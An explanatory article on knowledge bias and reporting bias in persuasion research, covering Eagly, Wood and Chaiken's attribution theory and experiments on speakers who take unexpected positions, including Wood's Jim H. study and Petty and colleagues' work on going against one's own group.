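# Knowledge bias, reporting bias and the persuasiveness of unexpected positions

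## What are knowledge bias and reporting bias?

Knowledge bias and reporting bias are two reasons a listener may doubt a speaker. A listener who suspects knowledge bias believes that the speaker's view of the facts is distorted, while one who suspects reporting bias believes that the speaker is unwilling to say accurately what he or she knows. The social psychologists Alice Eagly, Wendy Wood and Shelly Chaiken set out the pair in a 1978 article, *Causal Inferences About Communicators and Their Effect on Opinion Change*, to explain why speakers often persuade people better when they take a position that their listeners did not expect of them. The same ideas apply to a current dispute about AI. Some of the people and companies that build the most capable AI models warn that the technology could end in catastrophe, and their listeners disagree about whether these warnings are honesty that goes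 against the speakers' own interests or a kind of advertising.

Suppose a town councillor tells the local cycling club that closing the high street to cars would bring the shops more customers. She ran a cycling charity for ten years before she stood for office. A listener might doubt her for two different reasons. She may be sincere but wrong, because at the charity she read many reports by people who dislike cars and met few shopkeepers who had lost trade. Or she may know that the evidence is mixed but not say so, because she wants the cyclists' votes.

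The listener can learn something about the high street from her remark only if the facts shaped what she believes and what she believes shaped what she said. A listener who suspects knowledge bias doubts the first condition, and one who suspects reporting bias doubts the second.

Wood (1978), in *Generality of the causal inference mediation of opinion change*, a master's thesis that Eagly supervised, explained that either suspicion can arise from the speaker or from the speaker's circumstances. Knowledge bias can come from a past job or from access to only part of the information. Reporting bias can come from a personal trait such as extreme politeness, or from an audience whose strong opinions make the speaker unwilling to be accurate. In the councillor's case, her background raises the suspicion of knowledge bias and her audience raises the suspicion of reporting bias. The 1978 experiment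 paired them the same way, but this pairing is convenient rather than necessary. If the councillor had seen no evidence except the cycling club's own survey, a listener could suspect her of knowledge bias whatever her career had been.

Both biases are inferences that listeners make, not measured faults in the speaker. A listener who knows only about the charity will suspect the councillor even if she has read the traffic studies carefully. Wood's own experiment shows that suspicion can change while the arguments stay the same. Her readers, all women studying psychology, saw an interview in which a fictitious student, Jim H., said whether the campus should restrict pornography. Wood varied what they had learned beforehand about Jim's views on free speech, and they thought him more biased when those views fitted the position he took. Listeners can also miss a real bias, since someone who has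 never heard of the charity has no reason to suspect the councillor.

Knowledge bias also differs from plain ignorance because it has a direction. Someone who thinks the councillor is biased can guess what she will say, whereas someone who thinks she is merely ill-informed cannot tell which way she will err. Birnbaum and Stegner (1979) argued that researchers had used "credibility" loosely, to mean believability, and would do better to split it into at least three parts: expertise, bias and the point of view of the person judging. A traffic engineer who had worked for the cycling charity, for example, would have plenty of expertise but would still attract suspicion.

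### Three possible causes of a statement

Psychologists call that guess an expectancy, a listener's prediction, before hearing the message, of the position the speaker will take. Wood measured it by giving 79 students the information about Jim's background without the interview on pornography. The students rated how likely Jim was to take each position on a 15-point scale, giving about 12 to the position that matched his views on free speech and about 4 to the one that clashed with them.

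Attribution theory describes how people explain behaviour, such as a speaker's choice of position. Gilbert and Malone (1995), in *The Correspondence Bias*, compare this reasoning to working out whether a balloon holds helium, where an observer should first subtract the effect of the wind. In their political example, a senator who speaks in favour of abortion rights may believe in them or may be pandering to a liberal audience.

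Those two causes are not quite enough for the study of persuasion, because a listener who believes the senator is sincere still has to decide whether to agree with her. Eagly, Wood and Chaiken therefore worked with three possible causes of a stated position: the speaker's characteristics, the pressures of the situation, and the facts that the message describes. The councillor may have taken her position because of her years at the charity, because she was speaking to cyclists, or because closed streets really do bring shops more customers. Only the last gives listeners a reason to change their minds about the high street.

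To get from the three causes to a prediction, they borrowed two principles from Harold Kelley, one of the founders of attribution theory. The first is discounting, which means that a person gives one cause of an event less weight when another plausible cause is also present. Either the councillor's career or her audience would be enough to explain her remark, so the listener gives less weight to the facts as a cause. A woman who ran a cycling charity may still be right about shops, because all three causes can operate together. But the listener has learned little from her remark, because she would probably have made it anyway. Its likelihood ratio is close to one, meaning that she would be about as likely to make it if it were false as if it were true.

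The other principle, augmentation, is that people give a cause more weight when it had to overcome something that pushed the other way. Suppose the councillor had spent those ten years running a motorists' association and made the same remark to a meeting of car-park owners. Her past and her audience would both have pushed her towards saying the opposite, or at least saying nothing, so something must have outweighed them, most obviously the evidence. Petty, Fleming and colleagues (2001), in *Individual Versus Group Interest Violation*, give the example of a politician addressing environmentalists. Listeners expect the politician to side with the environmentalists to win their votes. If the politician does not, listeners infer that the merits of the case must have been strong enough to outweigh the wish for votes.

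Since discounting and augmentation work in opposite directions, comparing an expected speaker with an unexpected one cannot show which of them is responsible for the difference. Separating them requires a comparison group with no particular expectations about the speaker. Wood had such a group, made up of readers who learned nothing about Jim's views on free speech. When she asked how much the factual evidence had influenced Jim, readers gave it more weight after an unexpected position than the comparison group did, while an expected position made no detectable difference. That looks like augmentation without discounting. When she asked how objective Jim was, an expected position lowered his rating below the comparison group's, while an unexpected one did not reliably raise it. That looks like discounting without augmentation.

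Another reason not to take discounting for granted is that people often fail to follow this rule of good reasoning. Gilbert and Malone describe a 1967 experiment in which Edward Jones and Victor Harris showed students essays for or against Fidel Castro. Some students learned that the writer had chosen a side freely, and others that a debate coach had assigned it. An assigned essay is no evidence of what its writer thinks, yet students still credited the writers of assigned essays with some sympathy for the side they defended, though much less than when the writer had chosen. Gilbert and Malone call this the correspondence bias, the tendency to attribute behaviour to the person even when the situation fully explains it.

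The Castro essays bear on reporting bias in particular, because participants judged what the writer believed, not whether the essay was right about Castro. If people tend to underrate the influence of a situation, some of the cyclists' neighbours who hear of the councillor's speech will take it as her honest opinion, however convenient it was that night. Her years at the charity are a fact about her as a person, and people seem to use such facts readily. Listeners may therefore suspect knowledge bias more easily than reporting bias, though this extrapolates from experiments with a different purpose.

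### From expectancy to a change of opinion

Put together, these pieces make a sequence with five steps. For the councillor at the cycling club it goes like this:

1. **Expectancy.** The listener knows about the charity and about the audience, and predicts that she will favour closing the street.
2. **Message.** She does favour it, and gives her reasons.
3. **Causal inference.** The listener asks why she took that position, and finds that her background or her audience would account for it.
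4. **Judgement of bias.** The listener concludes that her view of the facts is slanted, or that she is not saying what she really thinks.
5. **Change of opinion.** The listener moves only a little towards her position, or stays put.

Listeners use the same information about the speaker to predict her position before the speech and to explain it afterwards. The theory also holds that this causal inference affects their opinions indirectly. Deciding that the charity influenced the councillor should change what listeners think about the high street only by making her look biased.

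Wood tested that claim on data from 288 readers using path analysis, which fits a chain of regressions to a proposed order of causes. Readers' explanations of Jim's position (how much they attributed it to his views on free speech, and how much to the evidence) accounted for 10% of the variation in how biased they thought he was when the position was unexpected, and 14% when it was expected. In the unexpected condition, the explanations had no significant direct relation to opinion change, but perceived bias did, with readers who thought Jim less biased moving further towards his position. Perceived bias and the number of arguments readers could remember together accounted for 21% of the variation in opinion change when the position was unexpected, and 10% when it was expected. Among readers who knew nothing of Jim's background, explanations and perceived bias were unrelated, as one would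 expect if listeners reason from the speaker's background.

This is reasonable support for the sequence, but readers gave all of these ratings in one sitting, after they had finished the interview. The order of the steps therefore comes from the theory, and the data are consistent with it. Someone who found Jim's arguments convincing might have decided afterwards that he was unbiased. Whether the position was expected had a large effect on how readers explained it, a smaller effect on how biased Jim seemed, and a still smaller effect on what they ended up thinking about pornography. Wood also manipulated only knowledge bias, assuming that reporting bias would work in much the same way.

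### Being sincere and being right

The two suspicions can't be combined into a single idea such as trust, because a listener can think a speaker honest and still have no reason to believe what the speaker says. A grandmother who swears by a herbal remedy is not lying, but she may be wrong. In the 1978 experiment, a candidate for mayor gave a speech about industrial pollution. When his position matched his background, listeners judged him sincere but were less persuaded. In Wood's words, "sincerity did not imply a valid position". When his position matched his audience's views, listeners judged him insincere.

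Summaries can easily lose that difference. Blom (2013), in *Fact or Fiction*, a dissertation on why people believe news reports, presents the result of the 1978 experiment as a single finding that listeners thought speakers with expected messages were more biased, insincere and manipulative. But these three judgments don't all concern the same kind of bias. Insincerity and manipulation go with reporting bias, since both involve a gap between what speakers think and what they say. Wood's readers made the distinction without being prompted. When she asked them to rate Jim on a list of qualities, their ratings fell into three groups, which she labelled sincere, unbiased and nonmanipulative. Jim's background changed how unbiased he seemed but had no significant effect on how sincere or manipulative they found him.

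Later work supports the separation. In *When Sources Honestly Provide Their Biased Opinion*, Wallace, Wegener and Petty (2020) argue that bias is distinct from untrustworthiness and suggest that some earlier researchers conflated the two. On their account, listeners who see a source as biased will find it less credible even if they don't doubt its honesty.

Suspicions of knowledge bias and reporting bias therefore call for different evidence. Suppose a private email shows that the councillor told her sister exactly what she told the cycling club. The email is strong evidence against reporting bias, since she had no votes to win from her sister. It is not evidence against knowledge bias, because ten years at the charity would influence her private opinions as much as her public ones. A listener worried about knowledge bias would need evidence that does not come from her, such as shop takings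 from a town that has already closed its high street. Those takings could show that she was right, but they would not show that she had been candid.

A speaker's background may suggest a bias when her audience does not, or the reverse. If the former head of the cycling charity makes her case to hostile car-park owners, augmentation gives them more reason to think she is sincere, since she would be unlikely to annoy them by saying something she did not believe. It gives them no new reason to think that her view of the facts is sound. If the former head of the motorists' association makes the same case to the cycling club, her background cannot explain the remark, but a wish to please her audience can. Kelley's principles do not settle which speaker should be more persuasive. That depends on whether listeners think a biased view of the facts or a wish to please the audience is the more plausible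 explanation. The table gives the theory's prediction for each combination of background and audience, with the same claim about the high street throughout.

| | **Audience expected:** she speaks to cyclists, who welcome the claim | **Audience unexpected:** she speaks to car-park owners, who resent it |
|---|---|---|
| **Background expected:** she ran a cycling charity | Listeners can suspect both biases. They give the facts little weight as a cause, doubt both her view and her candour, and change their minds least. | Listeners suspect knowledge bias only. They think her sincere but doubt that she sees the facts straight, so she persuades them less than her sincerity alone would suggest. |
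| **Background unexpected:** she ran a motorists' association | Listeners suspect reporting bias only. They wonder whether this is her real opinion, may think her insincere or manipulative, and hold back. | Neither bias explains the claim. The facts are the most plausible cause left, so listeners think her both sincere and accurate, and change their minds most. |

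## What did the first experiments find?

Experiments on speakers who surprise their listeners came before the theory that explains their results. When Wood listed the evidence in 1978, the oldest study was from 1942 and most of the others were from the previous twelve years. In these studies, speakers whose positions did not fit their character or situation generally seemed more honest, sincere, expert and impartial, and they changed more minds. But few experimenters checked what listeners expected, and few asked them why they thought the speaker had taken that position.

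### A criminal, a candidate and an attractive stranger

Elaine Walster, Elliot Aronson and Darcy Abrahams ran the best known of these early experiments, published in 1966 as *On increasing the persuasiveness of a low prestige communicator*. People read a newspaper interview with an invented criminal, Joe "The Shoulder" Napolitano. In one version Joe argued that the courts should be more lenient, and in another that they should be stricter and more powerful. Other readers got the same arguments from a respected public official. Joe's case for leniency moved readers' opinions slightly in the opposite direction. His case for stricter courts was about as persuasive as the official's.

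Joe had the same criminal record in both versions, so low prestige alone cannot explain why his plea for leniency failed. Readers could attribute that plea to his wish to stay out of prison, but they could not explain his call for stricter courts that way. They may also have thought that a career criminal would know whether light sentences deter anyone. He would have had the same knowledge in the lenient version, but it did not make his plea persuasive. Perhaps readers credit a speaker with inside knowledge only once they stop suspecting his motives.

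Joe had something to lose from stricter courts, so *Being Human*, in Rozenberg Quarterly, is not quite right to cite the experiment as a case of people trusting a speaker who has nothing to gain. Augmentation applies to Joe because he had a reason to oppose stricter courts. It does not apply to a retired librarian, who has no reason to oppose them, even though she has nothing to gain from them either.

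Walster and her colleagues changed what the speaker said. Judson Mills and Jerald Jellison (1967), in *Effect on opinion change of how desirable the communication is*, changed only the speaker's audience. Students read a speech by a political candidate who wanted to raise the licence fee for trucks. Some were told that he had given it to railway workers, whose employers compete with trucks, and others that he had given it to long-haul truck drivers. The students agreed with him more when they thought he had addressed the truck drivers. Since his background and arguments were identical in the two conditions, this is a clean test of reporting bias.

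In their 1975 article, *An attribution analysis of the effect of communicator characteristics on opinion change*, Eagly and Chaiken applied the idea to a less obvious question, why attractive people are persuasive. A common answer is that people like them. A persuasion chapter from the textbook publisher Macmillan gives the example of the actor Dennis Haysbert, who appears in advertisements for the insurer Allstate. Viewers know that the company pays him and have no reason to think he understands insurance, yet he is an effective spokesman because he seems likeable and straightforward.

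Eagly and Chaiken reasoned that listeners expect attractive people to say pleasant things and unattractive people to say unpleasant ones. They gave undergraduates messages about the future incidence of venereal disease and the job market that graduates would face. The attractive speaker was more persuasive than the unattractive one when the news was bad, but attractiveness made no reliable difference when the news was good. If attractive speakers were more persuasive only because listeners liked them, they should have had an advantage with good news too. This is also one of the few early results in which the speaker sacrificed nothing obvious by taking the unexpected position, since an attractive person loses little by predicting a poor job market.

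All of these experiments compared an expected speaker with an unexpected one, so they could not separate discounting from augmentation. Koeske and Crano (1968), in *The effect of congruous and incongruous source-statement combinations upon the judged credibility*, paired statements with sources who might or might not be expected to make them, and also included a control speaker about whom listeners had no expectations. According to Wood, the expected speaker was slightly less credible than the control but just as persuasive.

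Wood also counted Koeske and Crano's study among those that did not always produce the predicted effects, along with McPeek and Gross's 1975 study of how people judged presidential campaign speakers. She suggested that these experimenters had perhaps failed to create the expectancies they intended. That may be right, but unless an experimenter measures expectancies, a supporter of the theory can explain any failure this way.

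In 2001, Petty and colleagues pointed out another problem with the early studies. In the experiments on expected positions, from Walster's onwards, they said, the surprising speaker had "always" gone against his own interests as well. Joe risked a longer sentence, and the candidate risked the truck drivers' votes. Listeners might therefore have been responding mainly to the sacrifice rather than the surprise. "Always" seems too strong, because it fits neither the attractive bearer of bad news nor Jim H., the student in Wood's experiment, who had nothing at stake when he departed from his usual views. But it does fit the most famous results, which people tend to have in mind when they say that unexpected speakers are persuasive.

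### A lawyer runs for mayor

Eagly, Wood and Chaiken designed their 1978 experiment to test both kinds of suspicion on the same speech. They told 355 undergraduates about a small town in the American West where the main employer was polluting a river. The company could change its waste disposal completely, which might put it in financial trouble, or gradually, which might ruin the river for good. They described the dispute evenly enough that students began with neutral opinions.

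The students then read a campaign speech by a lawyer who was running for mayor. The speech took the environmental side in every condition, and only the information about the lawyer and his audience varied. He had previously been associated with either environmental or industrial interests, which was meant to create or remove a suspicion of knowledge bias. His audience was either a group of environmentalists and business people who depended on tourism or a group of company workers, which was meant to do the same for reporting bias.

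The results on persuasion matched the theory's predictions. The lawyer's speech changed students' opinions more when it was unexpected, either because it went against his past or because it went against his audience.

Students who had expected the speaker's position because of his background said his background had been an important influence on it and thought his view of the problem was distorted. Students who had expected it because of his audience said the audience's opinion had been an important influence, and they also thought his position was less valid. He seemed less sincere only when his position matched his audience's opinion, so a measure of sincerity alone would have missed the effect of his background.

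One result did not fit the theory. If an unexpected position persuades because listeners conclude that the facts must have forced it on the speaker, students should have said that the facts influenced the lawyer more when his position surprised them. But when Eagly, Wood and Chaiken asked how important "facts" had been to his position, students gave much the same answer whether or not they had expected the speech. Wood later found the predicted difference when she asked about "factual evidence", and she attributed the earlier failure to this small change of wording. She may be right, since "facts" can mean many things. Still, only one of the two experiments found evidence that listeners make the inference the theory depends on.

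The larger problem is that the lawyer never argued the company's side, so the "unexpected" speaker was always a lawyer from industry or one speaking to company workers. Students might have trusted the industrial lawyer because he would know what new waste equipment costs and whether the company could afford it. Or they might have admired anyone brave enough to tell factory workers that their employer had to pay. Either reaction would make him more persuasive, even if students never considered what they had expected him to say.

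Including the opposite speech would solve this problem. If the mismatch makes a speaker persuasive, the former environmentalist should be more persuasive than the industrial lawyer when both argue for gradual change. If students simply defer to industrial experience, the lawyer should still be more persuasive. Walster and her colleagues' older experiment was better in this respect because they had Joe argue both sides. A second speech would also have shown whether surprises are equally powerful in both directions. People may find it more remarkable when a company man argues for protecting a river than when an environmentalist sides with a company.

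### Jim H. on free speech and pornography

Wood's master's experiment, which she and Eagly published in 1981 as *Stages in the analysis of persuasive messages*, addressed this problem. She surveyed 487 students about campus issues, excluded 120 who had no view on restricting pornography, and gave most of the rest an interview to read in which Jim took the opposite position to theirs.

Half of the students given background information therefore read about a Jim who supported free speech, and half read about one who did not. For each Jim, one position on pornography was expected and the other unexpected. The first Jim was a Unitarian who supported abortion rights and had written about free speech for a journalism course. The second was a Catholic who opposed abortion and had written about free speech for a religious studies course. Before reading his views on pornography, students saw the two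 similarly, except that the free-speech Jim seemed slightly more open-minded. The results did not depend on which side Jim took, so Wood could rule out the possibility that one kind of student was simply more convincing.

She also balanced the arguments. When Jim opposed restrictions, he said pornography gave people a harmless release and Scandinavian figures showed that sex crimes had fallen since it became legal there. When he favoured restrictions, he said viewers imitated what they saw and the Scandinavian figures showed that sex crimes had risen. In each version he also gave one argument for the other side.

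Readers thought Jim was less biased and more objective when he took the unexpected position. Differences this large would arise by chance less than once in a thousand times. But readers also found him less consistent, and they guessed that his true opinion was closer to the middle of the scale than the one he stated. They seem to have averaged what they knew of his past with what he said.

Opinions about pornography moved much less. Comparing the expected, unexpected and comparison conditions gave an F value of 2.57, where F is the ratio of the variation between groups to the variation within them. With 288 readers, chance alone would produce a ratio that large about 8% of the time, which is above the usual 5% limit. Expectancy accounted for a little under 2% of the variation in opinion change. Neither Jim with an expected position nor Jim with an unexpected one was reliably more or less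 persuasive than the comparison Jim, whose background readers did not know. As with Koeske and Crano's result, there is little sign that a predictable speaker is less persuasive than an unknown one.

In a footnote, Wood reported that the effect was significant at the 5% level on a one-tailed test, which counts only differences in the predicted direction. She justified using this test by citing earlier research. But a comparison of three groups has no single direction, so her justification is weak and the result is better treated as marginal.

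Wood also contradicts herself about when Jim was more persuasive. In her results section she wrote that opinions changed more when he took the expected position, but in her discussion she wrote that he was more persuasive when his position was unexpected. The sentence in the results is almost certainly a slip, because her one-tailed test could not have come out significant if the difference had gone against her prediction, and she described the experiment as a replication of the 1978 findings. Readers also thought Jim less biased when his position was unexpected, and those who thought him less biased changed their opinions more. Lumen Learning's psychology textbook cites the 1981 article together with the 1978 one for the claim that listeners may discount people who argue for their own interests, which also fits her discussion.

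Perceived bias may still have mattered even though the overall effect was small. Wood's path analysis shows a fairly strong link from perceived bias to opinion, at the end of the proposed sequence, and weaker links at the start. The table gives the coefficients for readers who met an unexpected position. Each coefficient is the number of standard deviations by which the second measure in a link changes when the first rises by one standard deviation and the other measures in that regression stay the same.

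| From | To | Coefficient |
|---|---|---|
| Weight that readers gave to the factual evidence as a cause of Jim's position | How unbiased Jim seemed | 0.24 |
| Weight that readers gave to Jim's views on free speech as a cause | How unbiased Jim seemed | about −0.17 |
| How unbiased Jim seemed | Arguments remembered | −0.21 |
| How unbiased Jim seemed | Opinion change | 0.40 |
| Arguments remembered | Opinion change | 0.32 |

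Multiplying the coefficients along the chain gives the size of an indirect effect. A reader who was one standard deviation above the average in crediting the evidence saw Jim as 0.24 standard deviations less biased. Multiplying that by 0.40 gives an opinion change of about 0.10 standard deviations, which is small for a reader who has already made the inference on which the theory rests. Each link is weak, so the effect shrinks at every step. This is one reason why the effect of expectancy faded between readers' explanations and their opinions.

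Readers who thought Jim unbiased also remembered fewer of his arguments (−0.21), and readers who remembered fewer arguments changed their minds less (0.32). The product of these two links, about −0.07, reduces the benefit of seeming unbiased from 0.40 to about 0.33. When Jim took an unexpected position, readers recalled fewer arguments than the comparison group, and probably fewer than when he took an expected one. A speaker who surprises people may therefore gain their trust but lose some of their attention, with the two effects partly cancelling out.

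Wood argued that her readers didn't care much about the topic and wanted an easy way to decide. Once they knew that Jim had gone against his own views, they had what looked like a good reason to believe him without studying what he said. When his position was predictable, or when they knew nothing about him, they had no such shortcut. In the comparison group, remembered arguments predicted opinion change slightly better than perceived bias did, which fits this account.

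Eagly and Chaiken's 1975 experiment does not fit it as easily, because their listeners remembered the most when the speaker took an unexpected position. Wood pointed out that disease and jobs mattered to undergraduates, who would have to think about both again. In her interpretation, an unbiased speaker makes people pay attention if the subject is important and lets them stop if it isn't. This is plausible, but she arrived at it after seeing both results, and the two experiments differed in much more than the importance of the topic. People can also remember an argument without examining it, and later researchers measured more directly how closely people examined the message.

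Wood also tested whether the effect depended on how extreme the position was. Half of her readers were told that Jim said pornography "possibly" should or should not be allowed on campus, and half that he said "definitely". She predicted that readers would reject the definite version whatever his background, because a position so far from their own could not seem like a response to the facts. Readers saw the definite Jim as more extreme and less objective, but they were just as willing to be persuaded, and the advantage of the unexpected position was about the same in both versions.

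Wood suggested that people tolerate a wide range of opinions on subjects that do not involve them, so even "definitely" may have been within the acceptable range. She also suspected that her readers, knowing they were in an experiment, tried to be more objective than they would be at home. Either way, her results are a poor guide to how listeners respond to extreme claims about subjects they care about.

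### Students and small stakes

All 355 people in the 1978 experiment were undergraduates, and Wood's readers took part for course credit. Students are used to judging written arguments by strangers, and they may be more willing than most people to ask why an author takes a position. Results from students could therefore make this kind of reasoning look more common than it is.

Wood's list includes one study of ordinary householders. In *On the effectiveness of deviant- and conventional-appearing communicators* (1974), Cooper, Darley and Henderson had campaigners visit 120 homes and argue against the householder's view on whether a sales tax was better than an income tax. The message stayed the same, but some campaigners dressed conventionally and others did not. Follow-up interviews showed that the unconventionally dressed campaigners had changed more minds.

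Wood read this as support for the theory, but Cooper, Darley and Henderson had predicted it for another reason. They started from dissonance theory, which says that people feel uncomfortable when their actions and beliefs conflict. A householder who has chosen to listen to an argument against her own view needs to justify that choice. If the visitor looks respectable, she can tell herself that he was pleasant to talk to. If he looks odd, that excuse is harder to use, and she can reduce the discomfort by deciding that he had a point. This explanation does not require her to have any idea what oddly dressed people think about sales tax, and she may not have one. The study is therefore weak evidence about expectancies, although its sampling is the best of the group.

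The topics were also rather unimportant to the people judging them. Wood's readers rated the importance of restricting pornography at 8.86 on a 15-point scale, close to the middle, and the students in 1978 were reading about a river outside their own area. People affected by a decision might examine the speaker's motives more closely, or they might ignore the speaker and check the arguments. The conflicting results on memory are a reason not to assume that an effect found with unimportant topics carries over to important ones.

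Most of these participants were onlookers as well. The students who read the truck-fee speech were neither truck drivers nor railway workers, and nobody in the 1978 experiment worked for the company. They could admire a candidate for telling an audience something it did not want to hear because they were not in that audience. The truck drivers might have been much less impressed. The audience experiments therefore apply to people who learn of a speech, such as newspaper readers, and provide little evidence about how the people in the room would react.

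Expectancies are the other weak point. In much of this work, the experimenters assumed that listeners would expect a certain position from a criminal or a candidate, and did not ask them. Wood did ask, and her 79 predictors agreed strongly on what Jim would say. But her cover story made the connection hard to miss, because every reader learned from it that the interviews came from a study of how people's opinions on free speech related to their later opinions on pornography. That introduction alone could lead a reader to compare Jim's two interviews. Someone who hears a councillor speak about a high street usually has no such prompt, and may never think about the cycling charity.

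## When does an unexpected position fail to earn trust?

Listeners who trust a speaker may stop checking what the speaker says. Priester and Petty (1995), in *Source Attributions and Persuasion*, reasoned that some people dislike the work of examining arguments and will skip it if they can assume the speaker is telling the truth. In a preliminary study, they found that people associated an accurate message with honesty more than with any other quality in a speaker. They then ran three experiments that varied how honest the speaker seemed, either by giving people information about the speaker's past honesty or by having the speaker take an expected or unexpected position.

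Priester and Petty tested how closely people examined the arguments by using two versions of the same message, one with strong arguments and one with weak ones. This is a more direct test than Wood's count of remembered arguments. In a later experiment by Petty and colleagues, for example, students read an article proposing free tuition for some students in return for two years of service to their university. In the strong version, the university would spend the savings on research, teaching and recruiting outstanding professors. In the weak version, it would buy paint, mowing equipment and shrubs. An earlier group of students had mainly favourable thoughts about the strong arguments and mainly unfavourable thoughts about the weak ones.

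Readers who think about the article should like the proposal much more after reading about professors than after reading about shrubs, while readers who skim it or take the author's word should react similarly to both versions. The gap between the two reactions therefore measures message scrutiny, or how closely people examine the arguments.

In Priester and Petty's third experiment, people found speakers who argued against self-interest more trustworthy, and strong arguments had less of an advantage over weak ones. This happened mainly among people with a low "need for cognition", a questionnaire measure of how much someone enjoys effortful thinking. People who enjoyed such thinking examined the arguments whatever position the speaker took.

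A speaker with weak arguments can gain a lot from taking an unexpected position, because listeners who might have noticed the weakness stop looking for it. This can do harm because honest people can be wrong. For example, if a farmer opposes a subsidy that he would receive, his neighbours may rightly conclude that he means what he says, and then also accept his estimate of its cost, which he got from a pamphlet.

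However, surprise usually makes people think more. Petty and colleagues cited earlier experiments in which people examined a message more closely when its arguments were better or worse than they had expected, or when they learned that most people disagreed with them. They suspected that research on unexpected positions had found the opposite because its speakers had argued against their own interests. Listeners could easily explain such a position by deciding that the speaker was honest, and then had nothing left to work out. If so, a surprising position should make people think harder when they can't explain it by the speaker's honesty.

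### Going against one's own group

To find such a speaker, Petty and colleagues compared people who went against their own interests with people who went against the interests of a group they belonged to. In their first experiment, 66 students at Ohio State University read the opening paragraph of a letter about who should receive a scholarship at the University of Iowa. The writer was always Bill Johnston, a Black student whose parents had not attended the university. The readers were all White, and none had parents who had attended Ohio State.

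Some students learned that only one person could get the scholarship and that Johnston was a finalist. He argued either that he should get it or that another finalist, David Matthews, should. Others learned that the scholarships would go to a single group, and Johnston argued for either minority students or the children of alumni. The paragraph the students read ended before he gave any reasons, so they could judge him only by his position.

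They then rated how trustworthy, sincere and honest he seemed, on scales from −3 to +3. The table gives the average of those three ratings and how surprised they were.

| Whom Johnston supported | Trustworthiness | Surprise |
|---|---|---|
| Himself | 0.83 | 0.49 |
| Another finalist | 1.86 | 2.13 |
| His own group | 1.36 | −1.26 |
| Another group | 0.87 | 1.56 |

Johnston seemed more trustworthy when he gave up his own chance of the scholarship, as the older theory predicts, but not when he argued against his group. Students trusted him slightly less when he argued against it, although a difference of that size could easily arise by chance. They rated him about the same as when he had asked for the money himself. Yet arguing against his group was clearly surprising, and by these figures the difference in surprise between the expected and unexpected positions was larger for the group than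 for the individual.

Petty and colleagues explained this by noting that people value loyalty. Someone who argues against his own group may seem fair, because he has put its interests aside, but also disloyal, while someone who argues for his group may seem biased but dependable. If both reactions affect how trustworthy he seems, they can cancel out. An employee who warns the public about her own company might meet the same mixed response.

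The students' explanations of the letter give this some support. When Johnston's personal interest was at stake, they used an average of 1.14 personality traits to explain his choice, and 30% of them mentioned selfishness or selflessness. When his group's interest was at stake, they used an average of only 0.32 traits, and nobody mentioned either. They seem to have found his behaviour harder to interpret in that case. But Petty and colleagues did not report asking whether he seemed disloyal, so loyalty remains a plausible but untested explanation.

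The comparison also has a flaw on the individual side. A finalist who says that David Matthews deserves the scholarship more is being generous as well as surprising. Among students who read that letter, 39% explained it by calling the finalist selfless or something similar, and those who mentioned selflessness tended to rate him as more trustworthy. They may have rated him higher because he seemed kind. A speaker who opposes a subsidy that would benefit her is making a claim about the subsidy, and she need not seem kind.

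With only about 16 students in each version, finding no difference for groups would be weak evidence by itself. But Petty and colleagues repeated that half of the experiment with 48 more people, this time including a White writer whose parents were alumni as well as a Black writer whose parents were not. The average trust ratings were almost identical, at 1.42 for writers who went against their group and 1.38 for those who supported it. Readers again found writers who opposed their group much more surprising, whichever group they came from.

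### Surprise without trust

In the second experiment, Petty and colleagues tested whether this kind of surprise makes people examine arguments more closely. They gave one of the articles about free tuition to 288 White students, who again were not the children of alumni. The article's author was either a Black student or a White student with alumni parents, and the programme would benefit either his own group or the other one. The students rated the proposal on 9-point scales.

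| Readers | Author's position | Strong arguments | Weak arguments | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All | For his own group (expected) | 5.04 | 4.83 | 0.21 |
| All | For the other group (unexpected) | 5.94 | 4.65 | 1.29 |
| Low need for cognition | Expected | 5.00 | 5.35 | −0.35 |
| Low need for cognition | Unexpected | 6.07 | 4.45 | 1.62 |
| High need for cognition | Expected | 5.08 | 4.32 | 0.76 |
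| High need for cognition | Unexpected | 5.80 | 4.84 | 0.96 |

The quality of the author's arguments made no detectable difference when he supported his own group, but when he supported the other group, students were much more willing to back the proposal if the arguments were strong. Almost all of this difference came from students who did not enjoy effortful thinking, the same kind of people who, in Priester and Petty's experiment, examined arguments less when a speaker surprised them.

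Readers pay closer attention to an author who goes against his group, which helps him only if his arguments are strong. When they were strong, support for his proposal was 0.90 points higher than when he took the expected side, but when they were weak, it was 0.18 points lower.

Petty and colleagues also found something they had not predicted. Students liked the proposal more when the Black author went against his group than when he supported it (5.62 against 4.75), but the White author's position made no reliable difference (4.96 against 5.13). Petty and colleagues suggested that White readers might have paid more attention to the Black author's position. A simpler explanation is that students preferred the proposal that helped the children of alumni. It scored 5.62 from the Black author and 5.13 from the White one, while the proposal that helped minority students scored 4.75 and 4.96. The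 Black author went against his group by supporting the alumni proposal, and the White author did so by supporting the minority one, so the unexpected result is arithmetically the same as a preference for the alumni proposal. This does not undermine the finding about scrutiny, which did not depend on who the author was.

The experiment has other limits. Petty and colleagues did not include a speaker who went against his personal interests, so their claim that the two kinds of surprise have opposite effects on scrutiny depends on comparing this experiment with earlier ones. They also measured trust and surprise in one set of people and scrutiny in another, so they could not check whether the most surprised readers thought hardest. None of the readers belonged to either of the groups whose interests were at stake, and minority students might have been much less patient with an author who wanted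 the money to go to someone else.

Their account only partly explains the conflicting results on memory. On this account, Wood's readers remembered fewer of Jim's arguments when his position was surprising because their trust in him outweighed their surprise. Eagly and Chaiken's listeners, who remembered more when an attractive speaker gave them bad news, may have been surprised without having any special reason to trust the speaker, since an attractive person has no obvious interest in giving good news. But Jim sacrificed nothing either, so personal sacrifice may be the clearest reason to trust a surprising speaker, but not the only one.

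### A second motive

Suppose the councillor who used to run the motorists' association tells the car-park owners that closing the high street would help the shops. A listener credits her with following the evidence, but then learns that her husband is about to open a bicycle-hire business. Her past and her audience still make her position unexpected, but the evidence is no longer the only thing that could explain it.

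People don't always allow for such explanations, as the Castro essays showed. But psychologists who study suspicion have found that people are better at allowing for a hidden motive than for an order. In two of their experiments, people who learned that someone had followed instructions still took the behaviour as a sign of what that person was like. People who had reason to suspect that the person wanted to win favour, or to get out of an unwanted job, were more cautious about drawing that conclusion.

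Listeners may therefore suspect reporting bias more readily than the Castro essays suggest. They may overlook a speaker's situation when the speaker is under orders, as a press officer is, but notice it when the speaker could gain by pleasing the audience. A motive is also a fact about a person, which may be why people find it easier to take into account.

In related experiments, suspicious people thought more actively about the possible causes of someone's behaviour, but they were still willing to draw strong conclusions once they learned something that made the other explanations less plausible. If the councillor's listeners learned that her husband had abandoned his plans a year before her speech, they might trust her again.

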